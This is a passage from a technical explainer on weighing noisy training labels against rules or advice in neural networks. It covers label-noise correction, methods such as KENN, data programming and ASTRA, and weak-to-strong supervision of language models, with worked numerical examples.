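The correction works for any kind of article whose error rates are known and whose table has an inverse, so Das and colleagues went too far in calling it impossible to model systematic noise. In general, though, the noisy labels alone are not enough to work out those rates. Suppose 40 per cent of a group of articles have the label type 1. Perhaps 40 per cent are about type 1 and there are no errors, or all of them are and 60 per cent have the wrong label, or two thirds are and 40 per cent of those have the wrong label. All three possibilities produce the same data.

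*Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) gives a case where noisy labels cannot determine both the error rates and the true distributions without further assumptions, even though the errors depend only on the true label. *MIND* (2026) makes the same point about errors that vary between examples, and assumes some structure in them to make them identifiable.

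### The same data from opposite truths

There is a real impossibility behind the statement by Das and colleagues, but it is different from the one they describe. Suppose 1,000 articles cite work on obesity, all of them have the label type 1, and the rule prefers type 2. There are two possible explanations:

- The articles are about type 1. The labels are right and the rule is wrong.
- The articles are about type 2. The rule is right and the labels are systematically wrong.

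The network receives the same articles, labels and rule in both cases. A deterministic algorithm must therefore give the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong in one of them. Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem, because an algorithm that answers "type 1" 70 per cent of the time is right 70 per cent of the time in the first case and 30 per cent in the second.

This applies to every value of α, to pseudo-examples and to noise correction. In learning theory, the method of induced distributions serves a similar purpose. Diochnos uses it to show what no algorithm can learn when an adversary can alter both the examples and the labels.

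In both cases here, however, one of the sources is perfect. The right label cannot be learned without further evidence because the sources conflict and nobody knows which to trust. Noise in both sources is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. If the data are wrong 40 per cent of the time and the advice 30 per cent, the right label can still be learned as long as somebody knows that both are usually right.

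That evidence has to come from outside the labels and the rule. Having a reliable expert read one article would settle this example, since all 1,000 have the same true label. Knowing how the errors arose could also settle it. If the labels came from a hospital system known to confuse the two diseases in adults, the second explanation would be much more likely. Anyone who sets α is in effect making a judgement of this kind, with or without evidence.

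### Choosing α with noisy labels

The usual way to choose a setting like α is to try several values and keep the one that does best on a validation set, a part of the data held back from training. If the validation labels contain the same systematic errors as the training labels, this procedure favours the wrong α.

Suppose a rule gives the right label for each article it covers, and it covers a tenth of the articles. In that tenth, 70 per cent of the labels in the data are wrong. The labels on the remaining articles are all right, and the network predicts them correctly at any α below 1.

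| α | True accuracy | Accuracy on validation labels |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.29 | 90% | 97% |
| Above 0.29 | 100% | 93% |

In the tenth of the data that the advice covers, a low α makes the network repeat the majority error, so it agrees with 70 per cent of the validation labels. With a higher α, the network gives the right answer but agrees with only 30 per cent of those labels. Anyone choosing α by these scores would therefore reduce the weight of the advice or remove it. A larger validation set from the same source would only make them more confident in that wrong choice.

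Random noise causes less trouble. If noise flips 20 per cent of labels regardless of the article, networks with true accuracies of 90 and 80 per cent score about 74 and 68 per cent on the validation labels. The better network still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from ten points to six, so a reliable comparison needs more examples.

This holds for accuracy but not for log-likelihood, which even random noise can bias. With plenty of data, a network gets the best log-likelihood on noisy labels by matching their frequencies, errors included. The best α by that measure is therefore 0 whenever the advice would move the network's probabilities away from those frequencies, even if towards the truth. Advice may still improve the score when data are scarce, since a small sample gives poor estimates of the frequencies.

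A validation set with checked labels avoids both problems. Patrini and colleagues remark that practitioners often clean part of their training data to estimate the noise, and that choosing between models often requires such cleaned data anyway.

### What changes in a real network

All these thresholds assume that the network can treat every kind of article separately. In practice, it uses the same parameters for all kinds, so what it learns about one affects its predictions for others.

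In the extreme case, a network cannot distinguish two groups. Suppose all 1,000 articles in the two groups are about type 1 and have the right labels, but a wrong rule covers 300 of them. The labels contribute 1,000(1 − α) in favour of type 1 and the rule contributes 300α against it, so the network ranks the right label first for any α below about 0.77. The threshold is higher than 0.5 because the labels of the 700 uncovered articles also count towards type 1. But at an α of 0.8, the network gets all 1,000 articles wrong, including the 700 to which the rule doesn't apply.

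The effect of clean labels can spread between groups in the same way. If 70 per cent of the labels are wrong in a group of 300 examples and all are right in a similar group of 700 with the same true label, a network that treats the groups alike learns a probability of 0.79 for the right label without any advice. If the larger group has a different true label, treating the groups alike lowers the probability the network learns for the right label in the smaller group. Most real networks fall between treating such groups exactly alike and treating them separately.

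A very flexible network can go wrong in the other direction by memorising individual examples. Each training example then has its own data error rate of either 0 or 1. If 70 per cent of the labels are wrong, the advice is right and α is 0.4, a network that pools the examples gives the right label a probability of 0.58. A network that memorises them gives the right label a probability of 1 where the training label is right and 0.4 where it is wrong, so it gets 70 per cent of its training examples wrong. The advice needs a weight above 0.5 to overrule a memorised label, compared with 0.29 when the network pools the examples.

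Memorisation also makes noise correction fail. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, tested forward correction with the exact table of error rates, which nobody has in practice. Accuracy still peaked early in training and then fell to the level of a network trained without correction. The theory holds for unlimited data, but a network trained on one label per example can fit that label perfectly, so the label errors don't average out.

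Feng and colleagues found that limiting the network's freedom can help. In one version, they trained only the last layer on top of a network that had already learned to represent images without labels, and also blended pairs of training images. They tested this version on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. With a noise level of 90 per cent spread evenly over the categories, it reached 82.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 42.7 per cent for ordinary training and 42.9 per cent for forward correction alone. But when 40 per cent of the labels were wrong in a less even pattern, it reached 80.2 per cent, compared with 85.0 per cent for ordinary training. Giving the network more labels for each picture, up to ten, also steadily improved the results, since the errors could then average out within a single example.

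Stopping training early has a similar effect to limiting flexibility, because networks tend to learn broad patterns before they memorise exceptions. Before the network memorises exceptions, the pooled thresholds are a better guide than those for single examples. Early stopping helps with errors scattered among similar articles, but probably helps much less with systematic errors, which form a broad pattern themselves.

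When a network learns one kind of article separately and starts with a probability of 0.5 for each of two labels, stopping early cannot change which label is more probable. The probability moves straight from 0.5 towards the mixture, so the label that will end up ahead is already ahead after the first step. A network that starts out favouring the right label, as KBANN does when its rules are good, can keep that label if training stops in time. Here too, knowing when to stop requires some labels that are free of the error.

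## 2016 to 2026: setting, learning and adjusting the weight

An advice weight fixed before training has to suit every rule, every kind of example and every stage of training. From 2016 onwards, several research groups tried more flexible methods. Some changed the weight during training or let the user set it afterwards, while others had the program learn how far to trust each rule. The methods differ mainly in where they get their evidence about a rule, which determines what happens when the rule or the labels are wrong.

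### A weight that rises during training

Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, train a network to imitate a corrected copy of itself. They call the network the student and the corrected copy the teacher. At each step, the program takes the student's probabilities, p, and shifts them towards labels that satisfy the rules:

q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(−Cλ(1 − r(y)))

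Here r(y) is how true the rule would be, from 0 to 1, if the label were y. The user's confidence in the rule is λ, and C sets the strength of all the rules together. The program rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The student then trains on

(1 − π) × (loss on the label in the data) + π × (loss on the teacher's probabilities),

so π does the job of the advice weight α.

Their main test was to classify review sentences as positive or negative. The rule is that a sentence of the form "A but B" has the same sentiment as B. If b is the student's probability that clause B is positive, the rule's truth value r is (1 + b)/2 for the label "positive" and (2 − b)/2 for "negative". Suppose the student gives the whole sentence a 0.6 chance of being positive but clause B only 0.1. The truth values are then 0.55 and 0.95. With C at 6 and λ at 1, the values Hu and colleagues used, the teacher's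 probability for "positive" drops to 0.12. If the label in the data is "positive" and π is 0.4, the student trains towards 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.65.

A teacher built from an untrained student is unreliable, so the weight π starts at 0 and rises as 1 − 0.95ᵗ, where t is the number of training iterations. It reaches 0.40 after 10 iterations, 0.64 after 20 and 0.92 after 50. Maclin and Shavlik did the opposite with their football-playing agents, reducing the weight on the advice as the agents gained experience.

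| Reviews | Network without the rule | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 87.2% | 88.8% | 89.3% |
| Film reviews | 81.3% | 81.6% | 81.7% |
| Product reviews | 84.3% | 85.0% | 85.3% |

On the first dataset, adding the rule to the loss as a plain penalty gave only 87.5 per cent, and correcting the probabilities of an already trained network gave 87.9. The gains are still small. The student's 1.6 points amount to about 29 of the 1,821 test sentences, and Hu and colleagues do not report how much results varied between runs on this dataset. However, only about 15 per cent of the sentences contain the word "but", so one rule could not have changed much more.

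In a second test, on finding names in news text, rules that exclude impossible tag sequences raised the teacher's F1 score from 89.55 to 91.11. The student reached only 89.80, so most of the gain came from applying the rules at prediction time, and little of it passed into the network's weights.

The schedule depends only on how long training has run, so good and bad rules get the same weight. The rule is wrong, for example, about a kind of sentence that is always correctly labelled positive although the clause after "but" is clearly negative. With C at 6, the teacher divides the student's odds of "positive" for these sentences by about 20. If the network can treat this kind separately and training reaches the optimum, as in the derivation of the mixture formula, the student gives the right label a probability of (1 − π)/0.95. The weighted likelihood would give 1 − α, which is nearly the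 same when α equals π. The student favours the wrong label once π passes about 0.53, at iteration 15.

A correct rule of the same strength outweighs labels that are wrong 70 per cent of the time once π passes about 0.31, at iteration 8. By the end of training, the rule outweighs the labels in both cases. Hu and colleagues capped π at 0.9 in the names task to limit the effect of a noisy rule about lists, but a strong wrong rule would still far outweigh the labels at 0.9. They set the confidence λ by hand and left learning it to future work.

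### A dial for the finished network

Trying five values of α normally means training five networks. *Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations* (Seo, Arık and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepCTRL, which needs only one. Its two encoders each turn the input into a list of numbers, one meant for the task and the other for the rule. DeepCTRL multiplies the rule's list by α and the task's list by 1 − α, joins them, and passes the result to the layers that make the prediction. During training, each small batch of data gets its own random α. Afterward, the user can choose any α and see how the predictions change.

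Seo and colleagues draw the random values from a Beta(0.1, 0.1) distribution, which puts about 81 per cent of them below 0.1 or above 0.9. They found that this worked better than drawing values uniformly, presumably because the network learns the two extremes well and can interpolate between them.

For each batch, training minimises

α × L_rule + ρ(1 − α) × L_task,

where L_rule measures how badly the predictions break the rule and L_task measures their error on the data. The two losses may have very different units, a problem that Sill and Abu-Mostafa had met with their weight of 5,000. Seo and colleagues set ρ to the ratio of the two losses before training starts. If L_rule begins at 20 and L_task at 0.5, ρ is 40, and at an α of 0.5 each term contributes 10. This removes the need to search for a scale, but it balances the losses only at the start. An untrained network that happened to obey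 the rule almost perfectly would also give a ρ close to zero, and the data would then hardly count.

One test was to predict the next position and speed of a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) with friction. The rule is that the pendulum's energy can't increase. L_rule is the amount by which the predicted energy exceeds the current energy, or zero if it doesn't. Like a monotonicity hint, it has no effect on training once the prediction obeys the rule.

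Seo and colleagues considered a user who wants more than 90 per cent of predictions to obey the rule. DeepCTRL needed an α above 0.6 to achieve this on the validation data. With the same setting, it reached only 80.2 per cent on the test data, while an ordinary network whose fixed weight they had chosen to meet the same target reached 71.6 per cent.

They also found a way to adjust α for new data without new labels, by matching the share of predictions that satisfy the rule. On the validation data, the prediction error was lowest at an α of 0.2, where about 60 per cent of predictions satisfied the rule. On the test data, the share reached 60 per cent at an α of 0.4, and the error was lowest there too, so in this case matching the share worked better than reusing the same α.

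Seo and colleagues forecast weekly shop sales using a rule less certain than a law of physics, that raising a price should not raise sales. To measure violations, the program raises the price in the input slightly and checks whether the forecast goes up. They trained a network on products whose sales clearly tended to fall when prices rose, and for these the best α was 0.45. For a group that included products with a weaker link, it was 0.3. For products whose sales tended to rise with the price, the best α was 0, which switches the rule off.

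This flexibility could help when a single α doesn't suit every kind of article, because the user can set a low weight for one kind and a high weight for another. But the user still has to choose those weights, and in the sales test the choice was based on the forecasting error on recorded sales. Systematic errors in the records would therefore bias the choice, just as they do when someone picks α on a noisy validation set. Copying the rate of obedience doesn't avoid this problem, because the 60 per cent also came from labelled data.

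### One learned weight per rule

KENN, the method that adds a correction to a network's output scores, learns how large each rule's correction should be. In the version that Daniele and Serafini (2020), in *Neural Networks Enhancement with Logical Knowledge*, describe, a rule is a list of statements of which at least one should be true. Suppose the rule is that an article cited by one on type 2 diabetes is also about type 2. For articles x and y, the list is "x is not about type 2", "x does not cite y" and "y is about type 2". KENN raises the scores of these statements by

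w × exp(vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ),

where vᵢ is the current score of statement i and w is the rule's weight. The statement that already looks most likely gets most of the increase.

For example, suppose x has a score of 2 for type 2 and y has a score of 0.5. The score of "x is not about type 2" is then −2. The citation is a known fact, so the program gives "x does not cite y" a score of −500, and its share is zero. If w is 1, y's score rises by 0.92, which raises its probability of being about type 2 from 0.62 to 0.81. x's score drops by only 0.08.

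KENN's loss has no advice term. Training fits each rule's weight w to the labels along with all the other parameters, and w can't go below zero. Daniele and Serafini write that KENN therefore learns to ignore a rule that the training data contradict, which makes it robust to wrong knowledge.

They tested it on Citeseer, a collection of research papers on six topics, with the rule that papers cite others on the same topic. They repeated each experiment 500 times because the results varied so much with the choice of training papers. In one version the training and test papers formed separate citation networks, and in the other they all belonged to a single network.

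| Share of papers used for training | Network without rules | KENN, separate networks | KENN, single network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.4% | 60.1% | 65.2% |
| 50% | 68.0% | 71.4% | 74.4% |
| 90% | 75.9% | 76.8% | 80.8% |

Daniele and Serafini give the first gain with separate networks as 4.8 points, although the accuracies they report differ by 5.7. The network without rules received only the words in each paper, so citations could affect a prediction only through the rules. The comparison therefore can't separate the value of the rules from the value of the links. A column network, which learns from links without any rules, would have been a stronger baseline.

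The learned weights tended to be higher for topics where more of the training papers followed the rule. For papers on artificial intelligence, which followed their rule only about half the time, the weight varied widely between runs. But all six rules were sensible and nobody corrupted the labels, so this was a mild test of the claim about wrong knowledge.

When label noise is systematic, learning a rule's weight from the labels can discard a correct rule. Suppose there are two labels, a rule adds w to the score of the one it prefers, and the rest of the network scores both equally on the examples the rule covers. The maximum-likelihood w then makes the predicted probability of the preferred label equal to the share of labels that agree with the rule. If 90 per cent agree, w is 2.2. If 60 per cent agree, it is 0.4, and at 50 per cent or below it is zero. A wrong rule therefore gets a weight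 of zero when most labels are correct, as it should, but so does a correct rule when 70 per cent of the labels it covers are wrong.

If the errors affect only a small part of what the rule covers, w stays positive, but this may not help either. A flexible network can learn to subtract w for the affected group, because the loss depends only on agreement with the labels. Daniele and Serafini acknowledge a related limit of KENN, which typically works poorly with networks that could already satisfy the rules by themselves, since it adds no pressure to do so.

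Magnini, Ciatto and Omicini (2022) tested KINS, another network that learns the weight of its rules, on the splice-junction data from the KBANN experiments. They first counted how often the rules were right. The rule for one type of junction picks out 323 sequences, 295 of them correctly. The rule for the other type picks out only 31 of around 800 real cases, with no false matches. Raising the second rule's weight would make the network more certain about those 31 sequences, but the rule would still miss the rest.

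### Accuracy from agreement

A rule's accuracy can be estimated without labelled examples. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method of that name, which starts from unlabelled training examples. People write labelling functions, small programs that return a label for some examples and abstain on the rest. One function might look up a gene and a disease in a database, and another might search the sentence for a telling phrase. The method estimates how accurate each function is from how often the functions agree.

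This works if the functions make their mistakes independently. Write c for twice a function's accuracy minus 1, so that c is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. For any two independent functions, the share of examples on which they agree, minus the share on which they disagree, equals the product of their c values. Suppose three functions have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which makes their c values 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The first and second agree on 74 per cent of examples, the first and third on 66 per cent, and the second and third on 62 per cent. Subtracting the disagreements leaves 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Someone who knew only these three numbers could compute

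c₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64,

so c₁ is 0.8 and the first function's accuracy is 0.9. Ratner and colleagues fit all the accuracies at once by maximum likelihood, but the information comes from the same place.

The program then weighs the votes. If the first function outputs type 1 and the second outputs type 2, and the two types are equally common, the odds of type 1 are (0.9/0.1) × (0.2/0.8) = 2.25, a probability of 0.69. A network trains on these probabilities instead of labels.

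Ratner and colleagues compared this with scripts that take the first label any rule returns. On three tasks of extracting facts from text, each with two kinds of input features, F1 was 0.5 to 4.9 points higher than with the scripts. On the news task, only 1.4 per cent of the examples had labels from more than one rule, but unlabelled text is plentiful, so this still amounted to about 95,000 examples.

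Estimating accuracy from agreement can go wrong in two ways. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would produce exactly the same agreement as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so the user has to assume that the functions are mostly better than chance. Copied mistakes are a bigger problem in practice. Suppose two functions express the same idea in different words, with an accuracy of 0.6, and a third has an accuracy of 0.9. The first two always agree, and each agrees with the third on 58 per cent of examples. The same calculation then estimates the accuracy of the duplicates as 1.0 and that of the best function as 0.58.

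People often write functions that depend on one another, so Ratner and colleagues let users declare that two functions are similar, that one fixes or reinforces another, or that they never apply together. These declarations raised F1 by 2.3 points on a task of finding disease names. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (2017) notes that most work assumed the functions were independent, because users otherwise had to specify the dependencies themselves. Users can't declare a dependency they haven't noticed, such as two functions that rely on the same mistaken belief.

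### Trust that depends on the example

A rule that is 64 per cent accurate overall may be almost always right in one recognisable situation and wrong in another. In *Learning from Rules Generalizing Labeled Exemplars*, Awasthi, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) try to learn when a rule is right. They start from the fact that people often write a rule by labelling an example and then generalising from it. Someone who labels "How do you throw a housewarming party?" as a request for a description may write a rule for all questions that begin in similar ways. The original question is the rule's exemplar, a case where the rule is known to work.

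A second network estimates the probability g that a rule really applies to a given example. Where a rule covers an unlabelled example, the loss is

−log(1 − g(1 − p)),

where p is the main network's probability for the rule's label. With g at 0.9 and p at 0.2, the loss is 1.27. Training can reduce it by raising p, which means accepting the rule, or by lowering g, which means deciding that the rule has over-generalised. At a g of 0.1 the loss is only 0.08, and the rule has almost no effect on that example. The labelled examples help to decide which way to go. Training pushes g towards 1 on each rule's exemplar and towards 0 wherever the rule contradicts a label.

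Awasthi and colleagues tested this method on sorting questions into six types. They labelled 68 questions and turned each into a rule, which took 90 minutes. The rules covered 95 per cent of 4,884 unlabelled questions, but only 64 per cent of the labels they gave were right. Training on the 68 labels alone gave an accuracy of 72.9 per cent. Adding the rules by this method raised accuracy by 11.7 points, while the best of the seven other methods that used the rules raised it by 0.3 points. After the program dropped the cases with a low g, 98 per cent of the rules' remaining labels were right.

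Gains on the other four tasks ranged from 0.8 to 4.2 points. Awasthi and colleagues also adapted Hu and colleagues' teacher-student method to their noisier rules. The adapted method did worse than training on labels alone on four of the five tasks, by up to 2.9 points.

The exemplars contributed little. Without the term that ties each rule to its exemplar, accuracy on the questions fell by only 0.7 points, and the F1 score on spam messages rose slightly. The method also needed more than the 68 checked labels, because Awasthi and colleagues tuned the weight of the rule loss on a validation set of 500 labelled questions.

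In *Self-Training with Weak Supervision*, Karamanolakis, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) point out that rules rarely overlap. Across six tasks, an average of 40 per cent of examples matched no rule and 66 per cent matched fewer than two, which leaves little agreement to measure. Their program, ASTRA, adds a network trained on the few available labels as another source that votes on every example. A second network, the rule attention network, gives each source a trust value between 0 and 1 that depends on the example. ASTRA spreads any remaining trust evenly across the labels.

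Suppose one rule predicts type 1 with a trust of 0.9, another predicts type 2 with a trust of 0.2, and the network gives type 1 a probability of 0.6 with a trust of 0.7. The three trust values add up to 1.8 out of a possible 3, so the remaining 1.2 goes to an even split between the two types. The combined probability of type 1 is (0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 + 1.2 × 0.5) / 3 = 0.64. The first network then trains on these combined probabilities as well as on the labels, and the cycle repeats.

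ASTRA learns the trust values by minimising two terms, the usual cross-entropy on labelled examples and the entropy of the combined probabilities on unlabelled ones. The entropy is low when those probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so minimising it raises the trust in sources that agree and favours some sources over others when they disagree. For a question about the name of a reform programme of President Lyndon Johnson, two of the four applicable rules wrongly predicted that the answer would be a person. ASTRA gave one of them a trust of 0 and correctly followed the network and one of the other two rules.

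ASTRA's accuracy on the question task was 80.3 per cent, against 75.5 for the method of Awasthi and colleagues and 66.5 for training on labels alone. On average over the six tasks, ASTRA scored 3.1 points higher than the Awasthi method. Awasthi and colleagues had reported about 84.5 per cent for their method on the question task, but they used a different network and different labelled questions, so the figures aren't comparable. Removing the entropy term lowered ASTRA's score by 1.4 points, and removing the network's own vote lowered it by 3.2.

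Both methods can handle a rule that fails in a recognisable situation if the labels there are right. If the labels contain a systematic error, the program learns to discount a correct rule in exactly the cases where it is needed. A mislabelled exemplar does even more harm in the method of Awasthi and colleagues, because it produces a wrong rule and also seems to prove that the rule works. The entropy term in ASTRA has the same weakness as data programming, because sources that share a mistake gain weight by agreeing with each other.

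### Flawed rules and machine-written rules since 2025

Learned rule weights are still in use. *Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing* (2026), which models what learners know, gives each educational rule a learnable weight and compares the network with an identical one without rules. Other recent work has moved on to the newer problems of rules whose errors don't show up in the accuracy and rules that weren't written by people.

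*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) calls the first of these the "program pitfall". In the systems it examines, a neural network recognises basic features, called symbols, and a program written by experts reasons from them to an answer. Training uses labels for the answers only. If the labels are correct but the program wrongly states that a species with toothed leaves has smooth ones, the network can get the right answer only by reporting toothed edges as smooth, so training teaches it to do that. The final accuracy is high because the network has learned something false that compensates for the wrong rule.

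The paper compares Scallop, a system that trains networks through such programs, with Google's Gemini, which recognises the symbols from a prompt without this training. On a leaf dataset, Scallop described the leaf's edge wrongly in 58.8 per cent of the cases where it got the right answer and Gemini didn't, although agreement on this feature was fairly low. In a task on family relationships, Scallop reached a correct answer using an invented father and son.

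This failure is harder to notice than those of the earlier methods. A user who sees a KENN weight of zero at least knows that a rule and the labels disagree. Here the disagreement is hidden in the symbols, and the user needs separate labels for the symbols to find it.

*Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* (2026) uses a language model to produce the rules, which help predict how an environment will change. The program collects the mistakes that a neural model makes on a development set (examples with known answers). An automated loop then proposes rules to correct them, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini revises a failed rule up to three times. The program keeps a rule only if it improves accuracy on the development set. Each kept rule starts with a weight of 1, which the program later calibrates.

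Next, the program retrains the neural model, mainly on examples the rules don't cover. It keeps every training example on which no rule is active for the correct answer. It samples the others in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of active rules, so an example with four rules is a quarter as likely to be chosen as an example with one. The remaining mistakes then lead to further changes in the rules. Data and rules thus apply to largely different examples, whereas the weighted likelihood balances them against each other on the same examples. One drawback is that the neural model sees fewer examples in the areas where it might have compensated for a bad rule.

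The test on the development set filters out clearly harmful rules, but a useless rule can pass by luck. If a rule changes ten predictions and each change is equally likely to help or hurt, the chance that more of them help than hurt is 38 per cent. With four independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 85 per cent. A larger development set makes such accidents less likely to matter, but it doesn't help with systematic errors in the known answers.

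*Compliance-Aware Predictive Process Monitoring*, also from 2026, goes to the other extreme and puts some rules above the data. It predicts the outcome of a process, such as a hospital stay, from the steps so far. It leaves cases that violate certain rules out of one part of the loss so that they can't mislead the network. This would protect a correct rule from any number of bad records, which KENN can't do. But if the rule is wrong, the program leaves out the cases that could have exposed the error. *Π-NeSy* (2025) can check for conflicts before anyone chooses between the rules and the data. It can measure how reliable a training example is with respect to a set of rules, and check whether rule parameters set in advance match those learned from data. By the impossibility argument, however, these checks can't determine whether the rules or the data are right.

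Language models can also write labelling functions. In *ScriptoriumWS* (2025), models such as Codex, OpenAI's code-writing system, turn prompts into functions, and a standard method then estimates their accuracy without labels. This saves a lot of work but makes the assumption of independence less likely to hold. If one model writes twenty functions, several may contain the same error in different words, such as the rule that obesity always means type 2 diabetes. The method would then give them higher accuracy estimates because they agree, as it did with the two duplicates. Using several different models to write the functions might reduce the problem, though models trained on similar text could make the same error.

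*Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025) gives a language model labelled sentences and asks it for functions of at most ten keywords or patterns each. This bases the rules on evidence about the task, but the rules can also reproduce any systematic error in the labels and then appear to confirm it. The person's rule in the stop-sign example was valuable because it didn't come from the drivers' behaviour, and a rule derived from the same data lacks that advantage. *RuleChef* (2026) turns a language model's knowledge of a task into rules that people can edit, which at least gives an expert the chance to correct them.

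## 2023 to 2026: weighing imperfect supervision of language models

People who supervise large language models often can't check the answers properly. Their mistakes are then likely to be systematic, because the same kind of answer misleads them each time. Two methods from OpenAI add a second source of guidance and give it an explicit weight. One uses the model's own answers, and the other uses a set of written rules.

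### Learning from a weaker model

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves. They used a small language model in place of the person. They trained it on the correct labels for half of a dataset, had it label the other half, and then trained a much larger model, the student, on those flawed labels. Both models had already learned from large amounts of text, so the student might already know how to do the task and need the labels only to identify it.

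For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels and calculated how much of the gap in accuracy between the supervisor and this model the student closed. If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 75 per cent and the large model with correct labels 90 per cent, the student has closed half of the gap.

The main tests used 22 language datasets posed as yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, even with ordinary training on the weak labels. But they also copied many of the supervisors' mistakes, so Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards confidence in the student's own answers.

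### The confidence term

The loss for one example is

L = (1 − α) CE(w, p) + α CE(h, p).

CE is the cross-entropy, p is the student's probability of "yes", w is the supervisor's probability of "yes", and h is the student's own answer, rounded to 1 or 0. The two cross-entropies combine into one with a mixed target:

L = CE((1 − α)w + αh, p)

This is the split label of the weighted objective, except that the student's own answer replaces the label a rule prefers. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the student gives it 0.2, so the student's own answer, h, is 0. Without the extra term, the push on the student's score is 0.7 − 0.2 = +0.5. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.35 and the push is +0.15. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.175 and the push is −0.025, so the student becomes slightly more confident that the supervisor is wrong.

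The weight α starts at 0 and rises steadily over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. This presumably gives the student time to learn what the labels mean before its own answers count.

The cut-off for rounding also changes during training. In each batch, the program rounds the higher half of the student's probabilities up to 1 and the lower half down to 0. With a fixed cut-off of 0.5, the student could satisfy the confidence term by answering "yes" to everything. The adaptive cut-off prevents this but assumes that half the correct answers are "yes", which was roughly true in these datasets.

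Individual batches rarely split so evenly. If the labels fall at random, only 14 per cent of batches of 32, the size used here, contain exactly 16 of each label. Even a student that ranked every example perfectly would receive about two wrong targets per batch. Burns and colleagues found that balancing had little effect in most cases but improved results significantly in a few.

### Where the term helped

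With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the term raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. The benefit may be smaller than this suggests, because according to the paper's introduction, GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovers about half of the gap without the term.

The improvement came mainly from copying fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. For large gaps between the models, stopping training at the point that was best according to the correct labels, rather than the weak ones, recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap under ordinary training, but only about 5 with the confidence term.

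The term made smaller students slightly worse. It also had little effect or hurt performance when the student and supervisor were close in size, and on datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels. Other methods gave the best results for chess puzzles and for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, although they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets. Someone supervising a model that no person can check would have no such labels for choosing α.

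The type of error mattered as much as the number of errors. In a simplified test with linear classifiers, Burns and colleagues flipped labels at random, and the students became much more accurate than the labels. The students hardly improved on their supervisor when the errors came from a model they could imitate exactly, even though its labels were as accurate as the randomly flipped ones.

In a more extreme test, they wrote the supervisor's answer into every question, so that the student could copy it. The average share of the gap recovered fell to 0.2 per cent with ordinary training and 4.6 per cent (± 10.8 points) with the confidence term. The term still helped on several individual tasks, but systematic errors that are easy to learn remain a serious problem for it.

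### How a student confirms its own mistakes

A rule adds knowledge from outside the training data. The student's own answers can add what it learned from earlier text, but the same loss also reinforces the student's mistakes.

A simplified calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the student can treat one kind of example separately, the program rounds at a fixed cut-off of 0.5, and the supervisor gives "yes" an average probability of 0.3. The student's target is then (1 − α) × 0.3 + α if it currently answers "yes", and (1 − α) × 0.3 if it answers "no".

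| α | Target if the student answers "yes" | Target if the student answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 0.825 | 0.075 |

At an α of 0.25, a student that starts with "yes" changes its answer as its probability of "yes" falls below 0.5 and settles at 0.225. At an α of 0.5 or 0.75, it keeps answering "yes". A student that starts with "no" also keeps its answer at these values, so training can reinforce either answer, depending on where the student starts. The weighted likelihood, by contrast, has a single mixture as its optimum wherever training starts.

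When α is above 0.5, the supervisor cannot change the student's answer in this simplified case, however confident its label is, so the early part of training, when α is still low, matters a great deal. In a real network, examples share parameters and the cut-off moves, so answers can still change later. In both cases, the student needs to be right more often than wrong where it disagrees with the supervisor.

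### Later tests of the term

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a case where this requirement apparently failed. They trained Qwen-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on labels from either GPT-2 or the smaller Qwen-1.8B. The datasets were SciQ (science questions), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text) and CosmosQA (questions that need common sense).

| Supervisor and dataset | Supervisor | Student, ordinary training | Student, confidence term | Student, selective method |
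|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9% | 65.9% | 62.2% | 68.6% |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2% | 72.0% | 73.4% | 75.1% |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 83.8% | 88.1% | 89.5% | 90.6% |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9% | 80.9% | 82.5% | 83.4% |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 79.1% | 81.4% | 81.3% | 83.9% |

On BoolQ with GPT-2 as supervisor, the confidence term made the student worse than the supervisor. The same student could reach 89.9 per cent with correct labels, so it was able to do the task, but the weak labels had probably not brought out that ability well enough for its own answers to be a useful second source. With a better supervisor, the term helped on the same dataset.

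The selective method in the last column replaces the single α with a decision for each question. Lang and colleagues use a different dataset with correct labels to train the student to estimate the probability that it knows the answer. If this probability is above 0.8, the program uses the student's own answer as the label. Otherwise, it uses the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. In effect, the student's answer has a weight of either 1 or nearly 0.

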